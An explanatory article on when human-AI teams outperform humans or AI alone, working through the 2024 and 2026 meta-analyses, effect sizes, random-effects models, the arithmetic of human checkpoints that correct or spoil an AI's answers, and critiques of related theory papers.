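# When human-AI teams outperform humans or AI alone: the evidence from meta-analyses and experiments

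## What is compared, and what a human checkpoint is

Research on human-AI combinations compares how well a person and an AI system do a task together with how well each does it alone. The tasks range from reading medical scans and spotting fake hotel reviews to writing summaries. The best-known result comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people working without AI, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Thomas Malone, who directs the MIT centre behind the study, called this the team's most surprising finding in MIT Sloan's summary for managers, *When humans and AI work best together*, saying "Many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better". *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq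 and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis on 420 papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), almost none of them in the earlier set, and found the same pattern.

Both halves of the finding can be true of the same experiments because each half uses a different baseline. Most of the confusion about whether AI "helps" comes from this difference.

### Three conditions and four outcomes

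To test whether a human-AI team outperforms both humans alone and AI alone, an experiment needs three scores on the same task. In the human-alone condition, people work without AI. In the AI-alone condition, the system's answers are scored without human changes. In the combination, people and AI work together. Some experimenters put different people in the human-alone and combination groups, while others have the same people do both. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 synthesis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision.

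In an invented benefits office, caseworkers deciding alone get 70 of every 100 claims right. An AI system alone gets 79 right, and caseworkers who see the AI's answer before they decide get 76. Vaccaro and colleagues call these scores H, AI and HAI, and define four outcomes, which the office meets or misses as follows.

| Outcome | Condition | The invented office (H = 70, AI = 79, HAI = 76) |
|---|---|---|
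| Synergy | HAI > max(H, AI) | No: 76 is below 79 |
| Augmentation | HAI > H | Yes: 76 is above 70 |
| AI augmentation | HAI > AI | No: 76 is below 79 |
| Negative synergy | HAI < min(H, AI) | No: 76 is above 70 |

Here max(H, AI) is the larger of the two solo scores and min(H, AI) the smaller. Other authors call synergy "complementarity".

Caseworkers using the software make six more correct decisions per hundred than they did before it arrived, but three fewer than the software makes running unattended. A manager who makes the first comparison reports a success, while a colleague who makes the second reports a failure. Which baseline matters depends on what the office could do instead. If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the human alone is the sensible baseline, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure in such settings. But they think most people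 who talk about the promise of human-AI teams mean synergy, since otherwise one would simply use the better of the two.

Experiments have produced both results, sometimes with the same design. The 2024 synthesis describes one in which people had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the combination 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. The same experimenters repeated the design with pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. This time people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, which is synergy.

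In the 2024 definition, "negative synergy" means that the combination does worse than *both* the human alone and the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also use the term for an average that falls below the better of the two, which is a much milder failing. The invented office has negative synergy in this second sense, yet it still does better than its staff would without AI. Likewise, when a summary of this research describes combinations as doing worse than "humans or AI alone", this means worse than at least one of them.

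Many experiments never measure how the AI performs alone, so researchers cannot compute synergy from them. The 2026 synthesis therefore has 1,955 comparisons for augmentation but only 171 for synergy.

### Hedges' g: putting different scores on one scale

Experiments measure performance in different ways, such as the percentage of diagnoses that are correct, judges' ratings of summaries out of seven, or the minutes people take, and these results can't be averaged directly. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter in the handbook for reviewers of medical evidence published by the health-research organisation Cochrane, gives two ways to compare average scores, the plain difference between them and the standardised difference, which has no units. Both syntheses use a version of the standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is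 the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from the average), with a small correction for sample size.

Suppose 20 caseworkers in the invented office worked alone and another 20 worked with the AI, and that in each group the standard deviation was 12 points. Then

(76 − 70) / 12 = 0.50.

Statisticians call this raw figure Cohen's d. It is slightly too large in small samples. The course page *Calculating Effect Sizes* gives the correction factor as J = 1 − 3/(4·df − 1), where df is the total number of people minus two, here 38. So J = 1 − 3/151, or about 0.98, and g = 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. For the comparison with the AI alone, assuming the same 12-point spread for simplicity, d is (76 − 79)/12 = −0.25, which the correction barely changes.

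A positive g means the combination did better than its baseline, and zero means they did equally well. For measures where lower is better, such as completion time or number of errors, the researchers flip the sign so that positive always means better. By convention, about 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 2024 averages were 0.64 against the human alone, a medium-to-large gain, and −0.23 against the better of the human alone and the AI alone, a small loss.

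These labels can mislead, because g depends on how much people differ from each other and on how much the AI changed their scores. If the caseworkers' standard deviation had been 6 points instead of 12, the same six extra correct claims would have given a g of about 1, with no greater benefit to the office. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution in the 2026 paper that a common scale does not make a gain in speed worth the same as a gain in accuracy or creative quality.

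### Meta-analysis: averaging experiments that disagree

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of separate studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describes two stages. Reviewers first compute the same summary number for every study (here, g), then take a weighted average of those numbers. Each study's weight is usually one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how imprecise its estimate is. Large studies count for more because they have small standard errors.

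Two made-up experiments show how weighting changes an average. The smaller has g = 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4, so its weight is 1/0.4² = 6.25. The larger has g = 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, so its weight is 1/0.2² = 25. The plain average is 0.5, but the weighted average is (0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 25)/31.25 = 0.32, much closer to the larger experiment's result.

That calculation is called a fixed-effect analysis. It is usually interpreted as assuming that both experiments estimate the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance in who took part. This is hard to believe for human-AI experiments, whose participants include doctors, students and paid online workers, and whose tasks and AI systems vary just as much. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model in both syntheses. This model allows every experiment its own true effect, assumes that these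 effects scatter around some centre (usually in a bell curve), and estimates both the centre and the width of the scatter. The width also affects the weights. If the true effects in the two-experiment example have a variance of 0.1, each weight becomes one divided by the squared standard error plus 0.1, or about 3.8 and 7.1, and the average rises to 0.41. Small studies gain influence under random effects because each study now also carries information about the scatter.

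That scatter, called heterogeneity, is variation in the true effect from study to study, beyond what chance sampling produces. A common measure is I², the percentage of the variation among results that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues consider heterogeneity considerable when I² is between 75% and 100%. In both human-AI syntheses, I² is above 90% for augmentation and for synergy.

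When true effects vary this much, a negative average doesn't mean the effect is negative in every setting. Suppose the true effects centre on −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. With enough experiments, a reviewer could report a narrow confidence interval around that centre, entirely below zero, yet more than a third of the settings would have a true effect above zero. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable study should fall, would run from about −1.4 to 1.0. Deeks and colleagues complain that people often treat the average and its confidence interval as a summary of the whole analysis, although the confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the centre.

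A moderator is a feature of the studies that is associated with larger or smaller effects, and so may explain some of the variation in effects between studies. Two that matter throughout this literature are the type of task and whether the human or the AI scored better alone. In a decision task, people choose among given options or supply a number, such as when they judge whether a review is fake or predict a house's sale price. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. To test a moderator, reviewers regress all the effect sizes on the feature and check whether the average effect differs between its levels.

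These features are not randomly assigned to experiments, which limits what a moderator analysis can show. If the creation tasks in a collection also happen to use newer AI systems, researchers cannot tell from the regression which of the two made the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 moderator analyses exploratory for this reason. Deeks and colleagues hold that only moderators specified before anyone looks at the results can support reliable conclusions, and even then with caution, while those added later can only suggest hypotheses. In the 2024 synthesis, the researchers preregistered task type as a moderator. They did not preregister which partner was better alone, the moderator that had the strongest association of all.

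### The human checkpoint

A human checkpoint is a step where a person must review and approve an AI's proposed output before it takes effect. In a benefits office, software reads an applicant's documents and marks the claim as eligible or not, and a caseworker confirms or changes the result before the office pays or refuses. In breast screening, a program suggests a category for each mammogram, and the radiologist accepts it or enters a different one in the report. Departing from the AI's recommendation is called an override.

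The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats review at this point as the most consequential form of human oversight, because the person can still step in before anyone comes to harm. Most of the experiments test something close to this checkpoint, since the participant nearly always has the last word. But participants often work through the whole problem themselves, whereas a reviewer in an office may see little more than the proposed answer.

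Some of an organisation's reasons to install a checkpoint have little to do with average accuracy. One is legal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reviews the official guidelines on that article. Under those guidelines, a company cannot escape the restriction by having an employee routinely apply the system's output without influencing the result. Another reason is to prevent rare but very serious mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth including people who prevent such mistakes even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

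The usual defence of a human checkpoint is that the person will catch the machine's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that both the organisations that run such systems and the people subject to them commonly believe this, and also believe that human and machine work better together, but it disputes both beliefs. Its own definition of "meaningful" oversight also requires human involvement to improve the quality of the system's decisions.

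The defence of a human checkpoint is a claim of AI augmentation, meaning that the human and AI together outperform the AI alone (HAI > AI). The AI alone is the baseline because, without the checkpoint, its output would take effect without review. An experiment that finds only that people do better with the AI than without it does not test this claim. Where the AI alone outperforms the human alone, HAI > AI is the same condition as synergy.

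A reviewer can change the score only by overriding the AI. On a yes-or-no question, each override either corrects a wrong decision or spoils a right one. The invented office's AI gets 79 claims in 100 right and 21 wrong. A caseworker who approves everything leaves the score at 79, while one who corrects 10 mistakes and spoils 5 good decisions raises it to 84. The office's actual score of 76 would result if the caseworkers corrected 4 mistakes and spoiled 7 good decisions. Researchers would call the 17 AI errors they let through overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and the 7 spoiled decisions underreliance (rejecting the AI when it is right).

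## Theory: when a combination can beat its better member

Suppose the caseworkers in the invented benefits office, who get 70 claims in 100 right alone, settle every disagreement with the software by tossing a coin. The software gets 79 right, so the office can expect a score of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 79 = 74.5. A coin weighted to favour the software nine times in ten would bring the score to 78.1. No coin can bring it above 79. If the office uses the human answer for a fixed share *w* of claims, whatever the claim, its expected accuracy is

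w × H + (1 − w) × AI,

which is a weighted average, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers in it. The best fixed mixture is simply to use the better partner every time.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove this for any measure of error, assuming that for each kind of case the combination's error lies between the human's and the AI's. This assumption holds when a person picks one of the two answers, but it can fail for numerical estimates. If a valuer puts a house at £220,000, a model puts it at £180,000 and the house sells for £200,000, the average is exactly right because the two errors cancel. Averaging numbers is therefore an exception to the rule, though only 24 of the 370 results in the 2024 synthesis come from tasks with numerical answers.

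When the task is to choose between answers, the caseworkers can get past 79 only by relying more on the software for the claims it gets right and more on themselves for the claims it gets wrong.

### The ceiling: a perfect chooser

Imagine someone who sees both answers to every claim and always picks the right one if either is right. This perfect chooser fails only where both partners are wrong, so the ceiling on the combination's accuracy is

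1 − P(both wrong).

This ceiling depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap, so the solo scores alone do not determine it. If the errors are independent (the caseworkers are as likely to err on claims the software gets wrong as on any others), both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.21 = 6.3% of claims, and the ceiling is about 94%. If the caseworkers err on every claim the software gets wrong, the ceiling is 79%, the software's solo score, and synergy is impossible. If the two never err on the same claim, the ceiling is 100%.

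On yes-no questions, the ceiling can be high even when one member contributes no information. A tossed coin is right half the time, and its errors are independent of the software's, so a perfect chooser between the coin's answer and the software's would score 1 − 0.50 × 0.21 = 89.5%. The gain over the software alone comes entirely from the chooser's knowledge of which answer is right. The ceiling is therefore the most a pair can score by choosing between two given answers, and a real pair may have no way of getting near it.

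### Errors corrected against correct answers spoiled

When the AI is the more accurate partner, a person can improve on their own unaided score by accepting everything it proposes, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out. Beating the AI as well is harder. At a human checkpoint, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

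HAI = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s.

The combination beats the AI alone only if the errors corrected outnumber the correct answers spoiled, which means

s < c × (1 − a) / a.

An AI that is 90% accurate gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but also changes 54 of the correct answers to wrong ones, the final score is 900 + 40 − 54 = 886, or 88.6%. That is worse than the AI alone, even though the reviewer kept 94% of its correct answers. To beat the AI while correcting 40 errors, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 40 correct answers, or about 4.4% of the 900.

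The margin shrinks quickly as the AI improves. At 99% accuracy, the AI makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches the same 40% of errors corrects 4 of them, and so breaks even by spoiling 4 of the 990 correct answers, about 0.4%. A reviewer who kept spoiling 6% would lower accuracy from 99% to about 93.5%.

On a yes-no question, this condition means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the 90% example, the reviewer overrides the AI 94 times and is right 40 times, or 43%. With more than two options, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The calculation counts every mistake equally, so an organisation for which one kind of mistake is much more harmful would have to weight them by severity.

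A person's solo accuracy is a poor guide to when they should override the software. If the caseworkers' errors are independent of the software's and they always insist on their own answer, they correct 70% of its 21 errors, about 15, and spoil 30% of its 79 correct answers, about 24. That brings the office back to 70 correct answers. The office gains from their judgement only if they override selectively, on claims where they have a particular reason to think the software is wrong.

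Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give this bookkeeping a general form for yes-no decisions. They classify each case by whether the human's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. If the final decision always follows the two partners when they agree, only their disagreements matter, and two comparisons follow from the definitions:

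- The pair beats the AI alone if people rightly stick to their own answer against a wrong AI more often than they wrongly stick to it against a right one.
- The pair beats the human alone if people rightly give way to the AI more often than they wrongly give way.

Campagner and colleagues make no assumption about how people reach the final decision, and they let the way people combine their own answer with the AI's vary from case to case. This variation is needed because, by their summary, an earlier theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that a rule based only on the partners' overall accuracy cannot, in general, produce synergy.

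Their baseline setting assumes that the human's and the AI's judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed. They describe this as the idealised case in which neither partner has seen the other's output, and accept that it may not hold in many real deployments. Independence is a stronger assumption than their description suggests, because two partners can err together without seeing each other's answers, for instance when a scan is blurred. The classification also requires the judgement the reviewer would have made alone, which nobody records when a review starts with the AI's proposal. Counting corrected and spoiled answers requires only the AI's output, the final decision and the truth, so these counts are easier to collect in a working office.

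Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage can stop people from correcting the AI's errors. They found that synergy is still possible with some automation bias (a tendency to go along with the machine), as long as people and the AI make errors on different cases.

### Three tasks with the same simulated AI

The hotel-review and bird experiments that the 2024 synthesis uses as examples allow a rough comparison between real human-AI pairs and the ceiling. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 online workers. Each worker classified 30 items in one of three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and naming bird species. Within each task, one group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and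 a third saw those answers plus, on ten of the items, a short description of how the AI performed on similar items.

The researchers simulated the AI by fixing its answers in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one chosen subgroup and 1 of 5 in another, or 22 of 30 (73%) overall, but they told participants it was 90% accurate. The table shows the results beside the ceiling. The last column is calculated from the solo scores, assuming independent errors, and was not measured in the experiment.

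| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Combination | Ceiling if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change from human alone | 97% |
| Bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The bird pairs came within about 5 points of the ceiling, while the review pairs fell 19 points short of it. In the 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain the difference, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

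The combination scores in the table are probably higher than ordinary AI advice would produce, because they seem to come from the group that also received descriptions of the AI's weak spots. Cabrera and colleagues estimate that this group beat the group without AI by about 14 points on reviews and about 8 on birds, which closely matches the table's 69% and 90%. Even with the descriptions, the gain over unaided people on birds was barely statistically significant, with an interval from 0 to 16 points.

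The independence assumption is doubtful here too. Seven of the AI's eight errors were in the two subgroups, which the researchers had picked because models tend to fail there. The bird subgroups were pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of wren, which people may also confuse. If people and the AI tended to misidentify the same birds, the true ceiling was below 95%.

On one of those pairs, two kinds of woodpecker, participants working alone did significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answers, which led people to abandon what they knew. The group with descriptions recovered, because the warning was enough for people who could tell the birds apart.

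On hotel reviews, the same kind of warning did not significantly improve accuracy on the flagged items. Most of the overall improvement came from people following the AI more on the ordinary reviews, where it was nearly always right. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on all 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on all 10 flagged ones would have been right on 19 of the ordinary reviews and 7 of the flagged ones, or 87% overall, without reading any of them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

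### How much reliance has to vary

Donahue and colleagues work out how closely reliance must track each partner's strengths. They divide cases into types and record, for each type, the human's average error, the AI's average error and the weight given to the human in the final decision. In their example, doctors grading the severity of a disease alone are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.50. The table shows two situations with these same averages and weights, where half the patients are of each type.

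| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar strengths:** type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Different strengths:** type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In both situations the doctors give the algorithm more weight where it is better. Only in the second does the combination beat the algorithm. The general condition, for an AI that is better on average, is

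If the AI has the lower average error, and the combination's error in each case is a weighted average of the human's and the AI's errors, then the combination beats the AI alone when (human's average error − AI's average error) × average weight on the human < covariance of the weight on the human with (AI's error − human's error). The combination therefore has to give the human more weight in cases where the human does better relative to the AI, by enough to offset the human's higher average error.

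The covariance measures how strongly the weight on the human rises in cases where the human has the advantage. The left side is the loss from involving the weaker partner, which is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 in both situations. The covariance is 0.100 in the first situation and 0.175 in the second, where it exceeds the loss by 0.05. That difference equals the improvement from 0.50 to 0.45.

If one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, no weighting can produce synergy. Synergy is possible even when both partners find the same cases hard, such as low-resolution images, as long as the gap in their performance varies enough from one kind of case to another. Whenever there is synergy, the team does no better than the human alone on at least one kind of case. In the example, the doctors' error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 with the algorithm. If the types correspond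 to groups of people, the average improves while one group gets worse results.

These results can describe people who see the AI's answer, because the weight can stand for any degree of reliance, however it comes about. But they assume that the combined error on each kind of case lies between the two solo errors. That assumption fails if a reviewer stops paying attention because the AI is there and does worse than either would alone. The theorem also takes the weights as given, so an organisation cannot use it to predict whether its staff will choose good ones.

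It is hard to choose good weights without knowing how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a rational decision-maker who makes a numerical forecast and then receives the AI's. The decision-maker believes that the AI's forecasts track the truth to at least some minimum degree, but doesn't know by how much they exceed that minimum. Byun and Wilder ask whether any rule for using the AI's forecast is guaranteed to do no worse than ignoring it, whatever the AI's true quality, and to do better in at least one case.

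Such a rule exists if the human's errors and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, it exists only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is noise),

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the decision-maker thinks possible and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If a quarter of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, γ must be less than a quarter of δ. Better forecasters have less noise, so they can tolerate less overlap in errors. When the decision-maker knows exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, this difficulty vanishes, and any information that the AI adds is useful.

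Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Prompting the model to concentrate on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder compare the combination with the human alone, so their conditions are for augmentation. Synergy is harder to achieve whenever the AI is the better forecaster. They also assume that the person has made their own forecast before using the AI's. Someone who reads the AI's forecast first may drift towards it, which would make the two sets of errors more alike.

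### Confidence and overlapping errors

When two partners disagree, their confidence can indicate whose answer to use. Suppose a caseworker judges a claim eligible, and is right 90% of the time when this confident, or odds of 9 to 1. The software judges it ineligible, with a confidence that has proved right 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, if eligible and ineligible claims are equally common and the two partners' errors are independent, the combined odds are 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1 in favour of eligible, or about 86%. The calculation goes wrong if either partner's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, or if the two tend to make the same mistakes, because the second opinion then adds less information than the calculation assumes.

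In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model on this principle. It merges human and machine classifications and allows for differences in how people and algorithms express confidence. Byun and Wilder describe its theoretical result as a set of conditions under which a human paired with an AI does better than several humans or several AI systems together. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give a low correlation between human and AI errors as the main requirement, though not a sufficient one. They reuse Steyvers and colleagues' image data, which cover 1,200 images in 16 categories and 145 participants. Because a statistical model combines the answers in this approach, the results show how much useful information the two partners' answers contain. A person looking at the AI's answer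 may extract much less of it.

Guo and colleagues try to turn the requirement into a threshold on error correlation, which is 1 when both partners are wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 when their errors are unrelated. They claim that below the threshold some rule based on the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner, and that at or above it no such rule can. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than chance on yes-no questions, the threshold is roughly their accuracy. It falls as the number of options grows, to about a third of its yes-no value when there are ten.

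This result needs caution because Guo and colleagues only sketch the proofs and state that the formula is exact only near chance. They also say it means that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, but the correlation threshold in their formula rises with accuracy. For two partners who are each 80% accurate, the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1.

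The claim of impossibility has a more basic problem. Guo and colleagues assume that each partner receives evidence with bell-curve noise and that confidence reflects the strength of that evidence. Under those assumptions, a standard calculation shows that two equally accurate partners always gain by adding their evidence together, unless their noise is identical. Their ability to tell the two answers apart rises by a factor of √(2/(1 + r)), where *r* is the correlation between the two partners' noise. Two partners who are each 75% accurate would reach 83% together if *r* were 0, and about 75.6% if *r* were 0.9. Heavily overlapping errors make the gain negligible, which matters in practice, but they don't make it impossible.

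Guo and colleagues' data fit this milder reading. Combining the answers raised accuracy over the better partner by 4.2 points among human-AI pairs below their threshold, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points among pairs above it. They report 4,000 pairs from the image data, formed by matching each participant with each AI model, but 145 participants and 20 models can form only 2,900. They say the theory covers rules for merging two given answers, not discussion in which partners arrive at a new one.

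Guo and colleagues also state that human-AI teams fail to outperform their best member in 70% of studies, and they cite the 2024 synthesis for the corresponding 30% success rate. Neither percentage appears in the synthesis's text or supplement. The nearest count there covers decision tasks scored by accuracy, where 175 of 315 effect sizes (56%) fell below the better partner and 140 (44%) above it. One experiment can supply several effect sizes, so these are not percentages of studies. A recount of the synthesis's public data might produce a different share, but Guo and colleagues do not describe one. They present the 30% as a fact that their theory explains and report that their simulations reproduce it. Until someone can trace the figure, that match does not support the theory.

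## The 2024 synthesis of 106 experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled recent experiments to examine how often real human-AI pairs meet the conditions for synergy. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), described the work as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question.

### From 25 papers to 74

The study's first manuscript covered only 25 papers from a single year, according to the referees' reports and replies that *Nature Human Behaviour* published with the article as *Peer Review Information*. The manuscript scored them by a ratio, the human-AI combination's average divided by the average of the better partner alone. It also included experiments in which programmers and non-programmers wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early large language model. One referee liked the review of past papers, found the GPT-3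 work less compelling, and asked which features of the studies were associated with success. The researchers dropped the GPT-3 experiments and the ratio, and in July 2023 they ran a much wider search for studies.

They preregistered the rules for that search, putting them on public record in advance, which stops researchers from adjusting the rules to suit the results. They could still guess the likely answer, because their first 25 papers had often shown no significant gain over the AI alone.

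Each paper had to present an original experiment in which a person and an AI system worked on a task together. It also had to report scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the number of participants and the standard deviation in each condition, or enough information to work them out. Requiring all three scores excluded a lot of work on generative AI, where experimenters tended to compare people with and without the tool and did not score the tool alone. It also excluded any task that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help.

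The researchers searched the ACM Digital Library (computer science), the AIS eLibrary (information systems) and the Web of Science (journals in most fields) for work published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023. Each abstract had to contain a word for each of four ideas: people, AI, helping or collaborating, and an experiment. They then checked the papers that each qualifying paper cited and the papers that cited it, which could catch papers that used "algorithm" but never "AI".

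The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes. When a paper lacked a standard deviation, the meta-analysts calculated it from confidence intervals, standard errors or the raw data. When the numbers appeared only in a graph, they asked the experimenters for them and, if nobody replied, used software to read the values off the graph.

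### Several effects from one experiment

An experiment can supply many effect sizes because experimenters often test several versions of an AI system or score the same people on both accuracy and speed. These effects are not independent. Suppose a benefits office tests four screen designs for its AI software, each with a different group of 20 caseworkers, and compares all four groups with a single group of 20 who work alone. If the group working alone happens to include some unusually weak caseworkers, all four designs will look better than they are.

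Any two of these four comparisons share a group, so their results have a correlation of 0.5 if the groups are equal in size and spread. The variance of the average of all four is then 2.5 times what it would be if they were independent, so an analyst who treated them as independent would get a standard error more than a third too small.

Vaccaro and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they used a three-level random-effects model, which separates the sampling error in each effect size, the variation in true effects within an experiment (such as between the four screens), and the variation between experiments. This stops an experiment from gaining much influence merely by testing more versions. Given the variation they reported, an experiment with four effects carries only about a quarter more weight than an equally large one with a single effect.

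The second was a set of robust standard errors. Comparisons that use the same control group have correlated chance errors. The three-level model does not fully account for this, and the size of the correlation is hard to determine from a published paper. Robust methods instead treat each experiment as the unit of evidence and estimate uncertainty from how widely experiments scatter around the average. The test of the main result therefore has about 92 degrees of freedom, close to the number of experiments, whereas a naive analysis of 370 effects would have 369.

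### The pooled results

Vaccaro and colleagues draw four comparisons from the same 370 effects. The first two are the main results, and the other two are in their supplement.

| The combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of human alone and AI alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
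| The worse of human alone and AI alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

If caseworkers' scores in an office have a standard deviation of 12 points, these averages would put staff working with AI a little under 3 points below the better of staff or AI alone, and between 7 and 8 points above staff working without AI.

Most organisations would celebrate the 0.64 result, but one of the journal's referees questioned how much it meant. In an earlier draft, the researchers had called it "weak synergy". The referee pointed out that a strong AI can improve a weaker person's performance just as Google, Word or any other useful software does, without the person improving the AI's. The researchers renamed the result "augmentation".

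The third row is the most relevant to a human checkpoint. On average, the human-AI combination outperformed the AI alone by 0.30, though the interval just includes zero. This average combines two groups with opposite results. In the 249 comparisons where the AI was better than the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.53 (interval −0.74 to −0.32). In the 121 where the human was better, the combination beat the AI by 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76), which is unsurprising when the AI is the weaker partner. An organisation that would otherwise let its software run unattended has presumably judged it at least as good as its staff, so its case probably resembles the first group.

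The results vary widely around these averages, so the average synergy effect of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. I² is 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation. The true synergy effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1 (variance 1.19), almost five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the prediction interval for a new, comparable setting runs from about −2.4 to 1.9, and roughly four settings in ten would show synergy. For augmentation, the same calculation gives an interval of −0.6 to 1.9, and the combination would do worse than unaided people in about one setting in six.

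About three quarters of the variation in synergy lies between experiments and one quarter within them. Design changes within an experiment usually mattered less than differences in task, participants and AI system between experiments.

### Robustness checks and publication bias

Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis under different choices, and the two main results barely moved.

| Version of the analysis | Synergy | Augmentation |
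|---|---|---|
| Main model | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Effects grouped by paper instead of by experiment | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.04) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Without outlying effects (11 for synergy, 9 for augmentation) | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.69) |
| Without effects that the team had to estimate | −0.21 (−0.36 to −0.05) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.75) |
| Leaving out one effect, experiment or paper at a time | averages from −0.28 to −0.19 | averages from 0.61 to 0.66 |

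These checks rule out a single odd experiment or a misread graph as the source of the result, but they cannot correct for problems that all 74 papers share. Vaccaro and colleagues note that researchers choose tasks, people and ways of working that may not resemble real workplaces. Another problem is that the model weights each effect by its variance across participants and ignores how many items each participant judged. One experiment in the collection measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and another on as few as 15, and the smaller set gives a much noisier estimate of accuracy.

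The outcomes are also averages, so they barely reflect rare but serious errors. One referee pointed out that even a 0.1% error rate can be crippling in software. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by proposing composite measures that weight each kind of error by its expected harm. They could not apply such a measure because the experiments had mostly reported overall accuracy.

Publication bias should be assessed separately for the two results. If researchers and journals tend to publish only successes, small experiments with disappointing results will be missing. The small experiments that remain will show larger gains than the large ones, because a small experiment needs a big effect to look convincing. Reviewers look for this pattern in a funnel plot, which plots each effect against its standard error, and test for it with Egger's regression, which estimates whether effects grow with their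 standard errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results. The Egger slope was −0.67 (interval −2.39 to 1.04), and a rank-based test was also not significant. For augmentation, both tests pointed to bias, with an Egger slope of 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16). They suggest that selection would affect the augmentation results because researchers and journals have mostly been interested in whether AI helps people. They add that selection in favour of successful teams could hardly have produced an average loss against the better of the human or AI alone.

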